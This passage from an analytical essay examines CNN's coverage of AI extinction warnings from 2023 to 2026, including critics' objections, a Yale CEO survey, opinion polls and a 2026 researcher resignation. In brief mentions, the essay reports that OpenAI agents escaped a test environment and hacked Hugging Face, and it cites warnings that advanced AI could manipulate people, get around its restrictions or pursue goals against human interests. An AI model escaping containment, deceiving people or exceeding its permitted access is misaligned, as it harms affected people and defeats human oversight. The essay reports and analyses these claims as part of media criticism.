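### The distraction objection

In June, CNN published a story focused on the critics' views, Thorbecke's *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here*. It starts from the apparent contradiction that executives were warning that AI might end humanity while racing to put it into products used by billions of people. Thorbecke interviewed Bender and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had testified to Congress alongside Altman in May.

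Their basic objection was that far-off scenarios take attention away from present harms, as Narayanan had argued against the pause letter. Bender added an accusation about motive. If the public and regulators concentrated on "imaginary science fiction scenarios", she said, companies might get away for longer with "data theft and exploitative practices", by which she meant training on other people's work and outsourcing the worst of the data to low-paid workers. Marcus was more cautious. He thought some executives were "genuinely worried about what they have unleashed" and that others might want to steer attention toward abstract possibilities.

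The accusation does not explain why academics with no products to protect signed the statement. It also only partly fits Altman, who, as Thorbecke herself reported, had told Congress that using AI to manipulate voters was among his "areas of greatest concern".

Bender's argument about influence was stronger. She thought executives were presenting themselves as the only people who understood how to control AI, and that regulators who believed them would neglect the people AI was already harming. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden in May, according to Roose, and Altman supported government licenses for makers of the largest models. Licensing could make AI safer and favor companies big enough to comply.

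Bender asked why executives who sincerely feared that AI might wipe out humanity did not "just stop". Hinton had given one possible answer in May, when he said others would carry on if Americans stopped. That reasoning may be self-serving, but someone who acts on it can still sincerely fear extinction.

Fung's story included Hendrycks's reply to the distraction objection. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'", and that it would be reckless either to look only at present harms or to ignore them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) made the same argument that August, asking why people shouldn't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them.

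The reminder that the public and regulators could attend to both concerns is a reply to anyone who thinks the two are incompatible, but it does not settle Bender's worry about what they would actually do with limited time. Researchers later tried to test that factual question with experiments. Limited time can also be a reason to put existential threats first. Mecklin had said in 2022, when explaining the Bulletin's approach, that "if we don't pay attention to the existential ones first", no civilization will be left for the other issues to matter in. But that argument applies to AI only if AI is an existential threat, and he acknowledged that scientists disagreed about whether and when such a system would arrive.

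Some critics went beyond calling the extinction warnings a distraction and denied the danger. Bender and Alex Hanna later wrote in Scientific American that wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software were the real threat, and that AI's potential to wipe out humanity was "imagined". If they were right, any attention to extinction was wasted. Marcus was milder, saying in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (Jammot, 2023) that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". CNN's headline, "Forget about the AI apocalypse", was more dismissive than Marcus, one of the story's two main sources.

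Thorbecke included critics of the statement but no defenders. Hendrycks's reply had appeared in Fung's earlier story, which included no critics, so CNN readers needed both stories, published weeks apart, to follow the argument.

### Stuart Russell in CNN Opinion

An interview with Russell covered both kinds of risk. Its editor's note calls it the first installment of a CNN Opinion project called "Our AI future: promise and peril". The interview's publication date is uncertain. The web address of CNN's page (2023) contains 31 May 2023, but the page shows no publication date. The wire copy, Chia and Cianciolo's *We’ve reached a turning point with AI, expert says*, appears on the site of KTVZ, an Oregon station, with a far higher post number than Thorbecke's June story there. The station probably ran it after mid-June, and CNN may have set up its own page well before publishing. Although Russell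 had signed the statement, the interview may not have been part of CNN's immediate response to it.

Russell first discussed present harms, saying that recommendation algorithms on social media push people toward extremes, résumé filters discriminate by race or gender, and criminals use AI for automated blackmail. He then described misalignment, in which a system pursues objectives that differ from people's interests. He said a capable enough misaligned system would create "a chess match between humanity and a machine".

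Russell also explained why a chatbot might have goals, which Hinton had not done on Tapper's show. Developers train these models to imitate human writing, he said, and the people who wrote it had goals, so the models might acquire similar ones. He said nobody knew whether the models had goals of their own or even whether they could reason, which is more careful than Fung's flat assertion that they do not think for themselves.

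Russell proposed building AI that starts out uncertain about what people want and has to learn it, instead of systems that pursue a fixed objective. He admitted this meant redeveloping the field's theory and algorithms, and cited estimates that fewer than 100 people were working on this approach while tens of billions of dollars went into the usual one. In the meantime, he wanted regulators like those for aviation and nuclear power. Asked about the pause letter, he said he had not been involved in writing it, although the Future of Life Institute names him among the experts it consulted.

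### The Yale survey of chief executives

In mid-June Matt Egan of CNN Business reported on a survey that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, had taken at an online meeting of chief executives. The 119 respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. CNN had the figures exclusively. The wire copy of Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years* is undated, but Fortune covered the results early on 15 June, so CNN had published them by then.

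| Question, as Egan reported it | Answer | Share | Approximate number of executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI destroy humanity? | In five years | 8% | 10 |
| | In ten years | 34% | 40 |
| | Never, "not worried" | 58% | 69 |
| Is the potential catastrophe overstated? | Yes | 42% | 50 |
| | No | 58% | 69 |
| Is the potential opportunity overstated? | Yes | 13% | 15 |
| | No | 87% | 104 |

The headline's 42 percent combines the first two rows and represents about 50 people. Egan could just as accurately have written that most of the executives thought AI could never destroy humanity. He did report the size of that majority and described the group as sharply divided, but he opened with the many leaders who were "seriously worried".

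The answers do not fit together well. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 executives said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was *not* overstated. They may have taken "catastrophe" to mean something smaller, such as mass unemployment, or answered quickly. Egan reported both results without mentioning the overlap. The first question was also only about what AI *could* do, so executives who put the chance at 0.1 percent and those who put it at 50 percent would all have said yes. The reported answers add up to 100 percent with nobody choosing a later date, which suggests that anyone who thought AI could destroy humanity in 30 years, but not sooner, had no suitable option.

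The results also can't be generalized to all chief executives. Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023), in Fortune, noted that the meeting was by invitation only. Even a random sample of 119 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and that margin doesn't account for bias in Sonnenfeld's guest list. Running a company such as Walmart also doesn't make someone an expert on machine learning. The survey does show that, two weeks after the extinction statement, dozens of prominent executives outside the AI industry were willing to call the danger possible. Without an earlier survey, nobody can tell whether the statement or CNN's reporting had changed their minds.

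Sonnenfeld called the findings "pretty dark and alarming" and sorted business leaders into five camps, from "euphoric true believers" to "alarmist activists". He was the only person Egan interviewed about the findings, and Egan consulted no pollster or AI researcher. Egan also included the extinction statement and Hinton's remarks to Tapper, and mentioned misinformation and job losses in one sentence as more likely near-term effects.

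Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* credited CNN but turned a possibility into a prediction. Its opening sentence also said the executives thought AI "will end humanity within the next decade", although the article went back to "could" when it gave the detailed figures. Taylor kept "could" but rounded 42 percent up to "almost half".

Unlike Egan, Taylor also contrasted the survey with the views of a skeptic of extinction, LeCun, who had told reporters in Paris that week that the idea of AI gravely threatening humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". He agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought that this was many years away and that people were projecting a human wish to dominate onto them. He said that asking how to make such AI safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets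 reliable, but they could learn from engines that failed, whereas nobody would be left to learn from an AI failure that killed everyone. LeCun also said that if people realize a system is unsafe, "you just don't build it". That requires them to recognize the danger in time and to stop despite competition, and the heads of three leading labs had just signed a warning about extinction while continuing to build AI.

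## Criticism, public opinion and later coverage, 2023 to 2026

CNN gave the warnings of spring 2023 ample coverage. It is less clear whether this helped make extinction risk a mainstream subject, since that also depends on what the rest of the press did and whether any of the coverage changed public opinion or policy.

### CNN's share of the coverage

CNN mostly reported news that had started elsewhere. The New York Times broke the story of Hinton's resignation, and the pause letter and the extinction statement reached many newsrooms at once. Only the survey of chief executives was a CNN exclusive. People who never watched CNN could easily have seen the same warnings elsewhere, so it would be hard to separate CNN's effect from that of other outlets, even with good data.

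The data are also poor, because no known count of airtime isolates CNN's stories about extinction. The closest is Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, a study that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism released in May 2023. The researchers measured six months of ChatGPT coverage with Media Cloud, a database of online news, and the GDELT Project, which gives access to an archive of television news. They also interviewed academics and journalists about framing. The business channel CNBC had the most coverage. Among the three big cable news networks, CNN and Fox News gave ChatGPT more airtime than MSNBC did.

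That ranking is weak evidence about coverage of extinction, because it counts a segment on students cheating with ChatGPT the same as one on human extinction. The study describes CNN's coverage as dealing with education, the workplace and jobs. It also came out before the extinction statement.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT sparks media frenzy similar to Bitcoin in 2021* notes that article counts in the Columbia study peaked on 7 and 8 February 2023, when Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot. The pause letter came seven weeks later. The press as a whole was already covering AI intensively because of product launches, and the extinction warnings reached an audience that those launches had attracted.

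### The charge of media panic

The Columbia study begins with a list of headlines it presents as alarmist, including the title of CNN's video about Hinton, which warned that AI could kill humans. The study also criticizes some of the follow-up to Hinton's interview for giving the public a science-fiction version of the story. Nick Diakopoulos, a communication and computing scholar at Northwestern University, called this "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". Paris Martineau, a technology reporter, blamed shrinking newsrooms and the need for web traffic. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics program at Santa Clara University, thought coverage tended to follow what the companies said about their products. These are informed opinions, but the researchers did not sort headlines by tone, so the study can't show what share of the coverage was alarmist.

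Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had earlier written a book on coverage of Big Tech, made a broader accusation in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, describing the coverage of 2023 as "mass hysteria". She cited an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13 percent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. She also cited a Guardian writer's report that an article on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case companion. The readership figure shows that editors had an incentive to publish frightening stories, though not that they acted on it. The 13 percent figure does not measure extinction coverage, because the remaining headlines could include neutral ones and stories about present harms.

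Weiss-Blatt's main complaint is that news stories lacked context. She argues that two overlapping movements promoted the idea of extinction by AI: the rationalists, who gathered around online forums about clear thinking, and the effective altruists, who try to direct charity where it does the most good. A few very rich donors funded hundreds of organizations devoted to the subject, and news stories rarely mentioned them. She wants reporters to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work.

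CNN's first story does badly on that test. Kelly described the Future of Life Institute as backed by Musk but left out a cryptocurrency donation of more than half a billion dollars that it received in 2021, which readers deserved to know about. But knowing who paid for a warning doesn't settle whether it is true, and Weiss-Blatt offers little on that question. She writes that the movements' scenarios are "riddled with holes" but does not identify any. Her account also fits Hinton poorly, since he says he changed his mind after comparing how computers and brains learn.

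Jon Allsop and Mike Laws leaned the other way in Columbia Journalism Review a week after the extinction statement. They reported the doubts, including Bender's, but thought a debate among experts over an existential threat was enough to make AI an existential question. Journalists, they wrote, "may have to get used to covering it on such terms". This argument can hold even if the warnings are wrong, but only if the people debating them are well qualified, as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun clearly were. Otherwise, any fringe belief with a few credentialed supporters would earn the same treatment.

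But if the debate makes the subject news, reporters have to cover the debate. CNN's stories on Hinton and its first report on the extinction statement named no skeptics, so they did not meet the standard implied by either the argument for covering extinction or the argument against it.

### What the polls measured

Polls are the main evidence on whether any of this changed opinion. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about extinction on 3 April, a few days after the pause letter, and put the same question to 1,989 adults in November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result from late 2024. Monmouth University's January 2023 phone poll of 805 people, included in a collection by the research group AI Impacts, provides an earlier baseline. Results for 2026 appear in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which covers a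 poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, and in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Pollster | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Monmouth | Whether AI as an existential threat worries them | 55% worried |
| 3 April 2023 | YouGov | How concerned they are that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat |
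| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | Same question | 43% very or somewhat |
| November–December 2024 | YouGov | Same question | 36% very or somewhat |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat |

Only the three YouGov results in the table are comparable, and they fell. Hinton's interviews, the extinction statement and the Yale survey all came between the first two YouGov polls, yet concern was slightly lower in November than in April. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between 27 and 73 percent, because calling extinction likely is a much stronger statement than being somewhat concerned that AI could threaten survival. More than half of Monmouth's respondents were worried two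 months before CNN reported the pause letter.

Some evidence points the other way. In a separate tracking survey, YouGov (2023) found that the share of people naming AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by ten points, a sudden increase after six years of tracking. YouGov linked the rise to headlines about the extinction statement. This is plausible, but ChatGPT came into ordinary use in the same months, and the survey can't separate the two effects. YouGov also asked people to name top threats, not to say how concerned they were, so people who were already uneasy about AI may have just moved it up their list.

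Direct experience with AI may also have shaped public opinion. In April 2023 polling, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Frequent users may also read more news about AI, so this difference doesn't rule out an effect of coverage. In the same polling, 44 percent of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70 percent for nuclear weapons.

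Pew Research Center (2026) has a longer series on how Americans feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The question doesn't mention extinction, so the series doesn't directly measure extinction fears. The share of Americans "more concerned than excited" jumped from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The arrival of chatbots could explain the jump at least as well as the warnings could. Pew's figure was 51 percent in 2024, when YouGov's extinction figure had dropped by ten points, so general unease about AI does not seem to have depended on fear of extinction.

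By 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. If warnings in the news were the main cause of the increase, concern would probably have risen somewhat among conservatives too, unless the two groups followed very different news or trusted it differently.

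People can also be concerned without treating the matter as urgent. Only 6 percent of the voters in Jain's poll put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI out of their top two. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter can care about a third or fourth issue. Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33 percent). The pollster's 73 percent figure measures concern about a possibility, not how probable people think it is.

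### An experiment on distraction

Polls taken before and after a wave of stories cannot show whether the stories changed public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect of headlines more directly in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms to society, or its benefits, and then asked how much various risks worried them. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. Catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms.

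The result is evidence against one version of the distraction objection, that readers who learn to fear extinction stop caring about biased software. It doesn't address Bender's complaint, which was about companies and regulators. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, similarly says that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

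The experiments are also the best available evidence that extinction stories can change opinion, but they measured the effect immediately after people read a few headlines. YouGov's falling figures suggest that any similar effect from the 2023 stories either wore off or was too small to show up nationally.

There is even less evidence that the coverage affected policy. Weiss-Blatt observes that governments proposed strict AI rules shortly after the alarming headlines, but her only evidence of a link is the timing. Officials could also have heard about the risks directly from the labs' leaders, who met President Biden in May 2023.

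### Attention falls and returns

In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalled the open letters and warnings of 2023 on the podcast page for *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) and wrote, "And then: we moved on." It said people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This is one organization's impression, not a count of stories, but it is consistent with Gallup's (2026) finding that attitudes toward AI had improved for two years before cooling in 2026.

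The subject was still drawing coverage in the autumn of 2025, when a Fox News media columnist mocked The New York Times and The Washington Post for publishing apocalyptic essays again. The columnist conceded that the Times had balanced Bengio's fear of an AI-designed pathogen with a more hopeful view from Meta's AI chief, but asked which of the two a reader would remember. Quoting both sides may do less than press critics hope if one side's material is much more vivid.

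CNN was covering the subject again in 2026. On 4 June, its *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2026) covered Anthropic's call for a pause in global AI development. On 10 August, the same program reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was pushing back on the "doom" outlook. Between those broadcasts, the computer scientist Cal Newport appeared on *Amanpour and Company* and accused AI leaders of "doom trolling", as PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) records. Newport thought their warnings about their own products were misleading.

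On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is out. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views of the post. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reported over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. Both figures count how often the post was displayed, not how many people saw it.

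Forlini thought that Coxon's might be the first AI warning to break into the mainstream. Axios wrote that Americans had soured on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction "entered the mainstream conversation". If they are right, the 2023 coverage, including CNN's, did not make the subject mainstream. But in the April 2023 poll, nearly half of Americans were already at least somewhat concerned. It seems that many people knew of the idea in 2023 and would voice concern if a pollster asked, while in 2026 they brought it up themselves. Forlini noticed the change when reporters who don't cover technology asked her about the apocalypse in a group chat.

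She gave several reasons why this warning spread further than the earlier ones. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave the public a concrete case of AI out of control. People were already anxious about data centers and jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had also publicly agreed with Coxon. She did not list 2023 news coverage as a reason.

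### Coxon and Hinton on CNN

Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN on 9 September, a day after the post. As with Hinton, CNN was following a story that had already broken. WFMD's *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026), a Fox News column on a Maryland radio station's site, described television networks racing to put Coxon on the air. Coxon also spoke to Fox News, MS NOW, CBS and ABC.

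Hinton and Coxon had very different standing. Hinton, whom Tapper interviewed, was a Turing Award winner who had helped to invent the technology. The Fox column called Coxon "a guy no one's ever heard of". His authority came from three years inside two leading labs and from Hubinger's endorsement. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher, but Coxon had described his work as research on pre-training, the stage at which a company builds a model's basic abilities. He was well placed to see how fast the labs were moving, but that didn't make him an authority on whether anyone could control the result.

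Coxon was closer than Hinton to being a whistleblower, since he accused his employers of irresponsibility, whereas Hinton had praised Google. But whistleblowers usually bring evidence, and Forlini complained that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific incidents. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, presented the resignation as echoing concerns that people inside and outside the industry had already raised.

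Hinton told Tapper in general terms that a much more intelligent system would manipulate people and get around its restrictions, but he gave no date on the program. Coxon's post did include a date, though he was more measured on CNN. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he told Cooper that current AI did not threaten civilization and that he was frightened by how fast it was improving itself. He was more dramatic elsewhere, saying in one television appearance that AI could use hacking, persuasion or bioweapons, and telling CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI's development did not look so different from "Terminator".

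The sentence that made Coxon famous is a claim about what AI developers believe. Hubinger's reply supported it for at least one senior person, who put the odds of extinction in the next decade at over 10 percent. Coxon's sentence covered a shorter period, to the "end of the decade". Both statements are evidence about the danger only to the extent that the developers' judgment deserves weight. TMZ made the claim less clear by reporting it as Coxon's own belief and adding the condition "without regulation".

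Tapper had no guest to dispute Hinton, and TMZ's account of Cooper's interview with Coxon mentions no opposing guest either. Cooper did ask Coxon whether the companies' calls for regulation were "lip service". Coxon, who had just accused the same companies of recklessness, answered that they were "begging to be regulated". The two claims are compatible, because a company can race its rivals and still want a rule that binds all of them. Cooper questioned the industry's sincerity, as critics had long done, but did not challenge the forecast. Regular viewers of his program had heard a skeptic express doubts about the "doom" outlook on CNN a month earlier.

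People in power responded much more sharply in 2026 than in 2023. When Hinton left Google in 2023, the company thanked him for his work. Five days after Coxon's post in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "We need to slow down", in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing, and politicians in both parties wanted hearings or a pause. When a reporter asked President Trump about concerns over AI, he replied, "I don't have any."

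CNN then ran its own poll, released on 24 September. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reported that three-quarters of Americans felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, and nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited that it might surpass human intelligence. These results may owe little to Coxon. When Quinnipiac asked that month whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53 percent chose harm, little changed from March, when almost no one had heard of him.
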